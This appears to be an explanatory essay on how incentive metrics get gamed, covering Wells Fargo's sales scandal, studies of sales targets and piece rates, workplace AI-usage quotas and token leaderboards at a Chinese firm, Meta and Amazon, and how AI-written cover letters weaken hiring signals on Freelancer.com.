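Let *b* be the reward for each unit of the count, including whatever staff would give to avoid a bad review. They increase each kind of effort until the next unit costs as much as it earns. A unit of genuine effort earns b and a unit of fake effort earns 2b, so g = b and f = 2b. Therefore

count = b + 2 × 2b = 5b

value to the bank = b − 0.6 × 2b = −0.2b

A stronger bonus raises the count but lowers the value, because faking harms the bank more than the extra genuine effort helps it. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

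| | Genuine effort | Fake effort | Count | Value to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example, b = 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | −0.2 |
| Bonus doubled | 2 | 4 | 10 | −0.4 |
| Harm from faking halved, to 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | +0.4 |
| Fake effort adds 1 to the count instead of 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.4 |
| Faking costs staff twice as much | 1 | 1 | 3 | +0.4 |

Write *h* for the harm from a unit of fake effort, *k* for what it adds to the count, and *c* for how costly faking is compared with genuine effort. Then

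value = b × (1 − hk/c)

A bonus helps only if hk is less than c. In the original example, that would require h below 0.5, k below about 1.67, or c above 1.2. The bonus would therefore stop doing harm if faking became just over 20% harder for staff, perhaps because the bank phoned a sample of new customers.

These values leave out the cost of the effort, which the bank has to cover through pay. With that cost included, the best bonus rate is 1 if faking is impossible, 0.08 if faking is possible and the harm is 0.3, and zero in the original example. The same reasoning applies to any quota for something people can easily produce without doing useful work, such as queries to an AI tool.

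The last two rows also show why a reform can look like a failure. Making faking less rewarding benefits the bank but lowers its count of sales from 5 to 2 or 3. Tolstedt's division continued Jump into January for years despite complaints about junk accounts. One witness told investigators that Tolstedt was "scared to death" that ending it could hurt sales for the whole year.

### Sales timed to a deadline

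Wells Fargo's staff sometimes waited until January to open accounts that customers had requested in December, so that the accounts would count towards that month's campaign. The sales were real, but the delay made the monthly figures misleading. This milder kind of gaming is common in ordinary firms.

In *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts* (1998), Paul Oyer looked for signs of gamed sales targets in the accounts of American manufacturers. Salespeople and executives often have yearly targets, which give them a reason to pull sales forward as the deadline approaches. Companies end their financial years in different months, which helps separate this effect from seasonal changes in demand. If one toolmaker's year ends in June and another's in December, and each sells most just before its own deadline, the season cannot explain both peaks. Oyer found that sales were typically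 higher at the end of a company's financial year, and lower at the start of the next, than in the middle. Staff may also have worked harder near the deadline, so gaming may not explain the whole pattern.

In *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (2014), Ian Larkin measured how much gaming cost a leading seller of business software. Its salespeople earned a higher commission rate the more they sold in a quarter. If the rate were 5% on the first $1 million and 15% above that, a salesperson who had already sold $1 million would earn $30,000 for closing a $200,000 deal this quarter, but only $10,000 for closing it early next quarter. Even after giving the customer a 30% discount to sign now, the salesperson would earn $21,000. The company would lose $60,000 in revenue if the customer would otherwise have paid full price a few weeks later.

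Larkin found that salespeople agreed to much lower prices in quarters when their commission gave them a reason to close a deal. The resulting mispricing cost the company 6–8% of its revenue. Larkin's checks suggest that the company was not simply choosing to charge some customers less. Nobody forged anything, and the customers wanted the software, but the commission scheme rewarded salespeople for discounts that reduced the company's revenue.

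### Incentive pay that raised output

None of this shows that firms should stop paying for results. Edward Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) studied Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens. In 1994 and 1995, Safelite moved its fitters from hourly wages to a payment for each windscreen, with a guaranteed minimum. Because the company made the change in stages across the country, Lazear could compare the same fitter's output before and after the switch while other fitters were still paid by the hour.

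Output per worker at Safelite rose by 44% under the new system. About half of this came from the same people fitting more windscreens, and much of the rest from changes in who worked there, since the new system appealed more to fast workers. The company shared some of the gain with the fitters, whose pay rose by roughly 10%. Safelite didn't assign the new system at random, but it introduced the system in stages, which makes a general improvement in business an unlikely explanation.

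Fitters could have gamed the count by rushing. But a badly fitted windscreen tends to leak or break, the customer complains, and the company can tell who fitted it. Safelite made that fitter repair the work without extra pay, which in the model's terms made faking expensive. At Wells Fargo, by contrast, a customer who didn't know about an account had no reason to complain about it.

### Why managers believed the figures

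Accounting researchers use the term *surrogation* for the tendency to treat a measure as if it were the goal it stands for. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler tested this in *Lost in Translation* (2012) by having participants act as managers carrying out a company's strategy. Participants paid on a single measure of the strategy were more likely to treat the measure as the strategy itself than those paid on several. In a second paper, the same researchers found less surrogation among people who had helped choose the strategy. A company might therefore reduce surrogation by involving managers in choosing its strategy, paying them on several measures, or perhaps changing the measures from time to time.

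Surrogation plausibly explains the thinking of John Stumpf, the chief executive. Cross-selling had worked for decades, and surveys of customers and staff were positive, although some staff had falsified the contact details used for the customer surveys. In late 2013 Stumpf learned that the division was dismissing about 1% of its staff each year for improper sales. He and other leaders took this as good news because it seemed to show that the other 99% were honest. Raphaelson called the figure "mind boggling" because it was so low.

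But the 1% included only the people the bank had caught. If investigators caught one cheat in ten each year, 10% of staff would have been cheating. The annual figure also understates how many people cheated over several years, because at least 30% of the division's staff left and were replaced each year, so each year's dismissals included many recent hires.

Surrogation does not explain the conduct of leaders who could tell the measure from the goal. In 2004 Tolstedt wrote to Stumpf that a bank that paid its staff on daily sales alone was "asking for trouble", and that relying on one metric would lead to unfunded accounts of little value. Tolstedt's pay later depended partly on growth in the cross-sell ratio. In 2012 a colleague, explaining why the division had an unattainable sales plan, wrote that its head was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric".

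The bank's annual reports for 2014 and 2015 described the ratio as the number of products that customers "used", although the division's leaders knew that many went unused. In 2015 those leaders began developing a more accurate measure, "active cross-sell", which left out unused products. They considered publishing it but never did, partly because they feared that investors would ask about past sales practices.

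## Required AI use at work

Since 2025 many companies have pressed their staff to use AI tools, and some count how much each person uses them. The count is a proxy for useful work with AI, and it is even easier to fake than sales at Wells Fargo, because an employee only has to type something. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large Chinese medical-device company that required about 5,000 people to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. The team had the full text and time of every query, whereas researchers in Chicago and New York had to infer gaming from patterns in answers and scores.

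### A quota of 200 queries

The company opened the assistant to all staff outside production on 1 March 2025. It could search the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about ten minutes instead of 40 to 60. By the end of March, only 14.8% of the staff with access had sent a query.

On 31 March the chief executive's office made use of the assistant compulsory. Employees who missed the quota got a formal warning the first time, and those who missed it repeatedly faced a fine of 200 yuan (about $28), roughly 2% of a month's pay. By the end of April 46% of staff had used the assistant, and by the end of June 59%. About four in ten had still never used it, so either the company enforced the rule loosely or many people were willing to risk the penalty.

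The size of the fine gave people a reason to send queries quickly. Two percent of a month's pay is about three and a half hours' pay in a 170-hour month, so for someone who saw no use in the assistant, 200 queries were worth sending only if each took about a minute or less.

Among people who used the assistant in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Bunching like this also revealed the raised exam marks in New York. Many people also left their queries until late in the month. Each working day in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, and each of the last few days for 7–8%.

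Neither pattern proves that the queries were useless, because someone could ask 200 sensible questions, mostly in the last week, and then stop. The text of the queries is better evidence. Gong and colleagues found that 31% of the queries were repeated or unrelated to work.

### How the researchers sorted the queries

A query counted as repeated only if it exactly matched one that the same person had sent earlier that month. A language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, classified each query as clearly work-related, generic or off-task. A question about how to plan a trial batch for a new production line was clearly work-related. Generic queries, such as a question about columns in a spreadsheet, made up only about 3% of the total. Off-task queries included a request for a groom's wedding speech and a question about whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3 in fish. The model received the person's job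 and department but not the date, the quota or any sales figures, so it could not favor one period over another.

Three people independently sorted 1,000 randomly chosen queries to check the model. The model's agreement with their majority verdict had a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, if two sorters would agree on 70% of queries by chance, a kappa of 0.815 means they agreed on about 94%. The researchers also measured how close each query was in meaning to descriptions of the company and the person's job, which gave similar results.

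The 31% figure could be too high, because some people may have repeated a query hoping for a better answer. Repeats were concentrated near the deadline, however, which suggests they were meant to fill the quota. But the true share of filler was probably higher than 31%, because the test for repeats would miss an old query with one character changed, and the model was instructed to treat a single technical term from the person's field as clearly work-related, so a product name alone was enough. On a separate scale from 1 to 10, only about a quarter of the new, work-related queries in the first four months scored 10, which required a concrete product and a specific customer, dataset or constraint.

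### What disappeared when the quota fell

After three months, branches reported that staff found the quota difficult and time-consuming. In July 2025 headquarters halved it to 100 without first looking at what people had been asking the assistant. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and local managers interpreted the memo in different ways. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched to the new quota in July and eight more by December, while 15 kept enforcing the old one to the end of the year. The assistant showed people only their running total, so they learned the target from their branch. In each branch, counts clustered around 200 until the branch switched and around 100 afterwards.

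Because the branches switched at different times, Gong and colleagues could compare those that had switched with those that had not, much as Dee and Jacob compared states with new and existing school penalties. This comparison cancels out anything that affected the whole company, such as a holiday.

They estimate that the lower quota reduced use by 29 queries per person per month, or 30%. About 26 of those 29 queries, or 90%, were repeated or off-task. New, work-related queries fell by only 2.7, which could easily be due to chance.

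Lowering a target in this way tests what the target had sustained. If the higher quota had been sustaining useful queries, they should have fallen when it was lowered, but most of the queries that disappeared were filler. However, the test cannot detect the quota's effect on habits that had already formed. Someone who learned in May to prepare hospital visits with the assistant, and still did so in August, may have formed that habit because of the old quota, even though lowering it did not change what they did.

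The small change in useful queries is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 14 a month to a gain of seven, and the average change differs greatly between groups. In the table, people "near 200" are those who sent between 180 and 220 queries in at least one month under the old quota.

| Estimated change per person per month | All queries | Repeated or off-task | New and work-related |
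|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, main estimate | −28.7 | −26.0 | −2.7 |
| Everyone, allowing each branch its own trend | −32.0 | −23.3 | −8.7 |
| People near 200 | −59.3 | −39.3 | −20.0 |
| People not near 200 | +1.4 | −12.9 | +14.3 |

Allowing each branch its own trend lowers filler's estimated share of the fall from 90% to about 73%. People who had been near 200 sent 20 fewer new, work-related queries a month. Some of the missing queries were probably filler that the sorting had missed, but some may have been a real loss. The rest of the staff sent 14 more. Perhaps some of them had thought 200 was out of reach but 100 was worth attempting, which would fit a brief rise in first-time users when branches switched. Regression to the mean may also explain part of the difference between the groups, because people qualified for the first group by having at least one busy month.

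The most job-specific queries, those that scored 10, rose by 11.5 per person per month, a large increase on the pre-July average of 12 to 15. This rise is hard to explain if the lower quota damaged useful work across the company.

### The rise in sales

The company had individual results only for its sales staff, more than 500 people in eight branches. Their sales rose by an estimated 7% when the quota fell, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 14%. Sales trends had been similar across the branches beforehand, and leaving out any one branch made little difference to the estimate.

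An increase of 7% is surprisingly large for such a small change in routine. Sales staff sent about 30 fewer queries a month. If each query took two minutes, they saved one hour of a 170-hour month, or 0.6% of their time. They would have saved 7% only if each query had taken about 24 minutes. Gong and colleagues suggest that staff may also have used the assistant for better purposes, or that rushing to meet the quota had taken time away from selling at the end of the month.

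Their own figures allow a rough check of the 7% estimate. In months when a salesperson sent more repeated or off-task queries, sales were about 0.025% lower for each extra one. Each new, work-related query went with sales about 0.018% higher. Multiplying these figures by the changes in sales staff's queries gives a rise in sales of roughly 0.7%, a tenth of the main estimate. The calculation ignores when in the month people sent their queries, and the figures are only correlations. But it suggests that most of the 7% came from something other than the number and type of queries, or that the true effect is near the bottom of the interval.

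The branches may have changed something else at the same time. The switching dates depended on how each local HR team read the memo, not on random assignment. A team that quickly passed on good news may have belonged to a better-run branch. If that branch was always better run, the advantage cancels out in the comparison. But if its managers also cut other paperwork in July, the study's estimate of the lower quota's effect would include the effect of those cuts.

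Gong and colleagues found that a branch's size and earlier use of AI did not predict when it switched, but a test of only 42 branches can miss sizeable differences. Before July, people in the branches that later switched averaged 88 queries a month, against 67 in the branches that never did, and this gap was not statistically significant. The researchers also shuffled the switching dates among branches 1,000 times, and the real effects were far larger than those from most of the shuffled schedules. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but another change made in the same month could still have caused the effects.

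The finding about filler is therefore much stronger than the finding about sales. It draws on all 42 branches, and halving a quota should reduce the queries people send only to meet it. The study could not measure the output of engineers or office staff, so nobody knows whether the lower quota helped them.

### Token rankings at Meta

Unlike a quota, a ranking gives people no point at which they can stop, because each person's place depends on what everyone else does. In 2026 several American technology companies had rankings based on *tokens*, the units of text that an AI model processes, and running up one's count became known as "tokenmaxxing".

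An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics from company data. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that the leaderboard covered more than 85,000 people and listed the 250 who used the most tokens, with titles such as "Token Legend". Staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. The top user used about 281 billion, 400 times the average, according to *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Gergely calculates that the staff's tokens would have cost $900 million at public prices, though Meta probably paid much less.

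Meta engineers told Gergely that people at the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work, which was obvious from their prompts. Many colleagues were running AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, with little or no result. One long-serving engineer guessed that Meta wanted the activity as training data for its own coding models. Meta took the leaderboard down within days of a press report about it.

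Meta and its employees disagree about whether token use affected appraisals. In November 2025 Meta told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" for the following year, according to a press report quoted by Parekh in *AI*. Senior managers did not always distinguish impact from usage. Roytburg (2026), in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*, quotes Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, as saying "Keep doing it" and "No limit" about an engineer who spent as much on tokens as he earned and became five to ten times as productive.

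Meta laid off nearly 8,000 people in May 2026. According to 虎嗅网, 26 employees then sued, alleging that the company had considered token use when choosing whom to dismiss, without adjusting for time on sick or maternity leave. If this allegation, which is not a court finding, is true, someone could have lost a job partly because maternity leave lowered their token count.

In September Meta told engineers that it would not use token counts or "AI adoption dashboards" to evaluate them. In new appraisal guidance, it dropped "usage of AI" as a criterion and said that results could come from "AI or other means". A Meta spokesperson called this a clarification and said that the company had always judged people on their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" in reviews. *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that some employees disagreed.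 The change supports the employees, because Meta could only drop the criterion if the old guidance contained it, but it doesn't show how much weight managers had given to usage.

Cost and supply may have influenced the decision too. Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* cites a June report that Google had begun to limit Meta's supply of tokens. Some staff said they were relieved that the pressure was gone. Meanwhile, Meta was encouraging but not requiring staff to try Hatch, its unreleased agent, which uses more tokens than an ordinary chatbot.

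### Token rankings at Amazon

Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. A group of employees created KiroRank, which ranked colleagues by their use of Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. Employees could earn badges that appeared beside their names in the staff directory, according to Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating* (2026). Some had agents do pointless tasks to climb the ranking.

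Amazon said that usage would not count in performance reviews, but several employees told the Financial Times they believed managers were watching the figures. Another employee told the news site 404 Media that they had started gaming the ranking after hearing in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough. People could automate prompts unrelated to their jobs, and this employee called doing so "the most fun I've had at work", according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*. Amazon's assurance and the employees' fear could both be justified, because a manager can leave usage out of the formal rating and still form an opinion from it.

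Amazon closed KiroRank in May. The company told staff that the ranking had achieved its goal of making people aware of AI tools, but employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that the dashboard's makers had "good intentions" but that it had created extra costs, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*.

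A spokesperson said that KiroRank had never been "a formal or approved tool". The spokesperson also said that Amazon did not require teams to use AI or track whether they did, although it measured tokens to understand costs. These denials are hard to reconcile with a weekly target for developers. Amazon has since adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks how many engineers regularly use AI to write useful code.

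In October Amazon published a memo to its software engineers. Terkowitz (2026) introduces it in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, writing that the company's most productive engineers are not defined by their use of AI. The memo calls token counts and similar measures "deeply flawed" and warns that using them as targets could raise costs. It says an engineer whose work does not benefit from AI should explain why, and calls this "a finding, not a failing".

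Amazon kept the measures, though. The memo says they "correlate well with the outputs that matter" and that engineers and managers may use them, with care, when thinking about careers and teams. Human Resources Director's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026) notes that the memo does not say whether they count in formal reviews or promotions.

Even if the correlation is real, it may be a poor reason to push people to use more AI. Able and enthusiastic engineers probably use AI more and also deliver more, so getting a reluctant colleague to use more tokens may not make that colleague deliver more. The correlation could also weaken once people believe their careers depend on their token counts, as in the theory of distorted measures that economists apply to sales quotas. The memo more usefully advises managers to find out why the lowest tenth of users avoid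 AI and to check whether the highest tenth deliver correspondingly more.

Anonymous employees' accounts can establish that gaming took place at Meta and Amazon, but not how common it was. The Chinese company's 31% can't be used as an estimate, because its staff faced a fixed quota and a fine. Under a ranking with no upper limit, fewer people may game the metric, but they may do so to a much greater extent.

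### The case for requiring people to try AI

Many people at the Chinese company tried the assistant only because they had to. During a month of free access, 14.8% of staff tried it, and another 31% did so in the first month of the quota. Every branch started at the same time, so there is no comparison group to show how many would have tried it without the quota, but such a sudden jump is hard to attribute to anything else. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, found Amazon's token race unhealthy but told Roytburg that most people will not change how they work without an incentive.

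Some people who tried the assistant seem to have found it useful. With the quota at 100, a quarter of users sent more than 110 queries, although they gained nothing from the extra ones. Under the old quota of 200, only 5% sent more than 220. A small cluster remained at 200 after the change, probably because a few users were still aiming for the old quota out of habit.

Shopify, a Canadian e-commerce company, encouraged employees to use AI without setting a quota. It set up a token leaderboard in 2025, when AI coding tools were weaker and many developers had not tried them. Gergely thinks the leaderboard worked, partly because the head of engineering asked the heaviest users what they were building, which would have embarrassed anyone wasting tokens. Shopify later renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Tracking use this way did not prevent every kind of waste. According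 to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the chief executive, Toby Lütke, complained in September 2026 of "slop grenades", AI-written emails and code that take colleagues time to review.

A quota may also bring most of its benefit early but continue to do harm afterwards. At the Chinese company, 31% of staff used the assistant for the first time in April, 9% in May and about 4% in June, but people had to produce filler every month. A company that mainly wants its staff to try a tool could therefore require its use for a month or two and then drop the requirement, although nobody has tested whether people would keep using it.

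## Cover letters after AI writing tools

Staff at Amazon and the Chinese company gamed a count of their AI use, while job applicants use AI to improve the impression their cover letters make on employers. Before AI writing tools, a letter tailored to a particular job took time to write, so employers could treat it as a sign that the applicant was able and interested. A language model now produces such a letter in seconds.

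### Why a letter could reveal ability

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an action can reveal ability even if it is useless in itself. The action has to be a *costly signal*, which means that it is easier for able people than for others. In the podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a tribe that accepts only people who have killed a lion. The tribe may have no use for a dead lion, but killing one is much harder for weak people than for strong ones, so the test shows who is strong. If the tribe gets guns, almost anyone can pass.

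The same reasoning applies to cover letters. Suppose a job is worth 2 to every applicant. A unit of tailoring, such as a paragraph about one of the employer's requirements, takes effort worth 1 for an able applicant and 3 for a weaker one. These are manipulation costs like those in the Kenyan experiment, but here they depend on ability. The employer hires anyone whose letter has at least *L* units of tailoring.

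able applicants write the letter if 1 × L ≤ 2, so up to L = 2

weaker applicants write it if 3 × L ≤ 2, so up to L = 0.67

Any required level from just above 0.67 to 2 therefore separates the two groups. At a level of 1, an able applicant gives up 1 to gain 2, while a weaker one would have to give up 3 for the same gain, so doesn't try.

Suppose an AI tool cuts both costs a hundredfold, to 0.01 and 0.03. The employer can then separate the groups only by requiring a level between about 67 (2/0.03) and 200 (2/0.01). No letter can be that closely tailored. If the best possible letter has ten units, it costs an able applicant 0.1 and a weaker one 0.3, so everybody writes it.

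Making letters easier to write ruins this signal because quality has a ceiling. Without a ceiling, the employer could ask for 100 units of quality and learn as much as before. A tool can also ruin a signal by removing the difference in effort between able and weaker applicants. If a unit takes everyone 0.01 of effort, any letter worth writing for an able applicant is also worth writing for a weaker one, so the employer can't set a required level that separates them.

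### Tailoring and effort on Freelancer.com

Freelancer.com is an online marketplace where employers post short jobs, such as building a website. Workers reply with a bid (their asking price) and a short cover letter. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses the company's internal records of about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024.

To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade each letter from 0 to 2 on nine criteria. Five were specific to the job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal. The other four were more general, such as clear English and relevant experience. The job-specific criteria counted double, and they rescaled the total to run from 0 to 18. A letter almost identical to another from the same worker got zero on the job-specific criteria.

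The researchers measured effort as the time between when a worker first clicked on the job advert and when they submitted the application. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, this averaged about a minute and a half.

In that period, tailoring behaved like a costly signal. The same worker's letters scored higher when the worker spent longer on them. Among workers who got the job, those who had spent longer on the application were more likely to finish the work and earn a five-star rating. Employers could not see the time spent, but they could see the tailoring and were willing to pay for it. One standard deviation more tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by about $26, when the average bid was $149.

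In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a tool that writes a cover letter with one click. The table compares observed figures from the period before ChatGPT with those from the last four months of the data.

| | Before ChatGPT | Late March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value to employers of one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
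| Change in the chance of a five-star completion for each extra point of tailoring | +1.7 percentage points | About zero |

Letters written with the platform's tool had an average tailoring score of 11.9. Scores varied more than before because some workers used AI and others did not. Employers could still tell a tailored letter from a generic one, but they could no longer learn much about the worker from the difference. Time spent on an application still predicted a five-star completion almost as well as it had before ChatGPT. But among letters written with the tool, those that took longer had lower tailoring scores, so employers could no longer infer effort from tailoring.

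A language model might favor text that another language model wrote, which would distort the tailoring scores. Galdin and Silbert found the same reversal in the relationship between time and tailoring with simpler measures based on the words in the letter and the advert, so this bias is unlikely to explain the result. The comparison of two periods is a more serious limitation, because the average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63. Employers with less time for each letter might have paid less attention to letters even if nobody had used AI.

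### A simulated market without letters

The records don't show whether employers ended up with less able workers, because nobody measured ability directly. Other things changed too, and Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* explains that employers may already have been giving some of these jobs to AI. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a statistical model of the pre-ChatGPT market and used it to simulate what would happen if letters carried no information and nothing else changed.

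In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often than before, and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fall by 5%. Employers as a group lose nothing, because lower wages make up for less able workers.

Able workers lose out partly because they can't compete on price. In the model, doing a job tends to cost them slightly more, perhaps because they have better alternatives. Without letters, employers rely more on bids, and the lowest bids tend to come from less able workers. Profiles are a poor substitute for letters because the characteristics that employers can see, such as a worker's country and reputation on the platform, account for only about 3% of the estimated variation in ability.

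These simulated figures depend on Spence's theory. Galdin and Silbert inferred each worker's ability from their bid and effort, assuming that able workers find it easier to put effort into an application. If some workers wrote quickly because they were busy, the model would underestimate their ability. The simulation also removes the signal completely, whereas employers in 2024 still valued tailoring more than half as much as before. The 19% and 14% are therefore closer to a limiting case than to an estimate of what has happened.

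The observed effects are much smaller. After ChatGPT came out, the share of jobs that led to a hire fell by only 3%, and the completion rate fell by 1%. This is somewhat reassuring, but AI may also have helped weaker programmers finish work they would once have failed to complete.

### How employers responded

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studied the same platform in more detail around the launch of its writing tool. It covered 5.8 million applications for jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023, and measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the advert. This measure rewards repetition. One letter written with the tool mostly repeated the advert and scored 0.54 out of 1, about five times the usual score before the launch.

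Only some membership plans included the tool, so Cui and colleagues could compare workers who gained access with workers who did not. Using the tool raised tailoring by an estimated 1.3 standard deviations. Access raised tailoring most for workers who had written generic letters. Workers whose earlier letters were one standard deviation more tailored than average gained only about half as much as the average worker. The tool therefore narrowed the differences in tailoring that employers had been relying on.

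After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations that employers started with workers) weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The change came within a month and lasted until the end of the data. The link with callbacks weakened by about half among employers who had hired on the platform before and by just over a quarter among those who had not.

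The tool also affected workers who avoided it. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Employers could not see who had used the tool, so they gave less weight to every tailored letter, including those that had taken effort. Some workers who avoided the tool may have used ChatGPT instead, so the loss to people who wrote entirely by themselves is uncertain.

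Employers relied more on work histories. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarizes past jobs and reviews on the platform, grew by 22%. This favors established workers over newcomers, who have no reviews and could once stand out only through their letters. The shift may not help employers much, if Galdin and Silbert are right that reputation is a weak guide to ability.

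Cui and colleagues found no change in bids, wages, the share of jobs that led to a hire, or the share that workers completed. This does not contradict the simulation, because the signal had only weakened and the data cover just five months after the launch. But nobody has yet observed the simulated shift from able to less able workers.

Editing the tool's letters may still help. Workers submitted more than three-quarters of them within a minute of clicking the button. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer than usual, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference when the average was 0.44%. But workers may spend longer on jobs that suit them, so the editing may not have caused the difference.

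### Better letters without more interviews

Employers who hire graduates have little work history to judge them by. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues asked 137 Dutch university students to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT and saw a short guide to writing prompts. The others had no access to AI tools. Two recruiters from the company then marked each letter without knowing about the experiment.

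Letters in the ChatGPT group scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on average, a borderline result that could be due to chance. The gains were largest among the worst letters, as on Freelancer.com. But recruiters were no more likely to want to interview the students who had used ChatGPT. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect on interviews, but the marks for each part of the letter suggest why there might be none.

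ChatGPT clearly improved the introduction and the closing paragraph. Recruiters' interest in an interview depended mostly on clarity and on the section where students explained why they wanted the job, and neither clearly improved. Nearly three-quarters of the students whose chats the researchers analysed had asked ChatGPT for help with the content of that section. ChatGPT helped clarity by removing more than a third of the language errors, but hurt it by using longer words. In terms of Spence's model, the tool made the standard parts of a letter easy for everyone to write, but helped much less with the part that depended on the applicant.

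In a second experiment, 401 recruiters assessed some of the same letters. Some recruiters knew which letters had involved ChatGPT, while others knew only that some had. Those who knew which gave higher marks to the best letters written without AI and were more likely to invite their writers to the next stage. Without being told, recruiters could not distinguish the two kinds of letter any better than by guessing. A good writer who avoids AI may therefore get no credit for it.

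Abbas Nejad and colleagues used these results in a simulation of hiring and estimated that AI-written letters reduce the efficiency of matching people to jobs by up to 0.8%. The estimated loss is small and, like the results of the Freelancer.com simulation, depends on the model's assumptions. The abstract of the accepted version, *Labor market signals* (2026), says only that inefficiency may increase.

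### When AI makes ability easier to see

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) argue in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI tools can make applicants look more or less alike, depending on who gains most from them. Suppose an expert's pitch typically scores 60 points and a novice's 40. If AI adds 5 points to the expert's pitch and 20 to the novice's, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, and evaluators will often confuse the two. If it adds 20 to the expert's and 5 to the novice's, the gap grows to 35 and the expert is easier to spot. If the gains vary for reasons unrelated to expertise, they add noise and make pitches less informative.

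Art provides an example of an expert gaining more from AI. The science presenter Cleo Abram and a trained artist each made pictures with and without an AI image generator, and 3,000 people rated the results. Both people's pictures improved with AI, but the artist's improved more because the artist could ask for specific techniques and refer to art history. With only one person on each side, the comparison shows that experts can gain more, but not how often they do.

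Cowgill and colleagues tested the argument in 2023 with 343 people who each had experience in one field but not another. For example, a data scientist might write one pitch for a data-science job and another for a management consulting job. Each writer first wrote both pitches alone, then revised them with ChatGPT. Other participants, who had hired or invested in these fields, estimated the chance that each writer had relevant experience. They knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT.

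In the study, ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors by 4–9%. It also made the pitches more uniform in quality, and evaluators were willing to pay about $2 more per pitch for further evidence, such as a background check.

The loss of accuracy is less certain than that range suggests, because it depends on the measure of error. The average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could easily be chance. Half of the pitches came from people with relevant experience, so an evaluator who answered "50%" every time would have had an error of only 0.25. Evaluators were therefore too confident in their judgments even without ChatGPT, and the pitches contained little information for it to remove.

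Among writers from English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped novices more than experts, and evaluators' errors rose by about 18% by one measure. Among writers from other countries, it helped experts more, and errors by the same measure fell by about 16%. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts with limited English still know their field's technical terms, which helps them get a good pitch out of ChatGPT. A second measure of accuracy did not show a clear difference between the groups, so this finding needs to be replicated.

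The participants were online survey workers who earned about $12 an hour. Andrey Fradkin, who co-hosted a podcast interview with Cowgill, doubted that any of them were real experts and accepted the study only as a proof of concept. Cowgill replied that the theory requires only that some people know more than others. He added that AI may often help weaker people more because too many people already score close to the maximum on existing tests. This is the same ceiling as in Spence's model. A novice and an expert can both produce a nearly perfect cover letter with AI, but an expert may still do far better on an open-ended analysis of a difficult dataset.

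### A hiring model trained on old applications

Employers noticed within weeks that tailored letters had become less informative, but a hiring model trained on older applications would not adjust until someone retrained it. Before ChatGPT, each extra point of tailoring on Freelancer.com raised the chance of a five-star completion by 1.7 percentage points. Suppose a model ranks new applicants using this relationship. One worker uses the platform's tool to generate a letter with one click, and it scores 11.9, the tool's average, while another spends several minutes writing a letter that scores 7. The model rates the first worker's chance of success more than eight percentage points higher, although in 2024 the difference in tailoring no longer predicted success.

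The subprime mortgage models failed in a similar way. For cover letters, the error would be worst among those with the highest scores. Few letters scored above 12 before ChatGPT, and the highest-scoring letters led to jobs almost four times as often as the average letter. About half of the letters written with the tool scored above 12, so a model trained to copy employers' past choices would recommend many of the applicants who had put in the least effort.

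Retraining on recent results would correct this, but a model trained on several years of records, as Wisconsin's was, would keep part of the error until the old applications dropped out of the training data. Retraining would teach the model to ignore the letters, but it would not restore the lost information.

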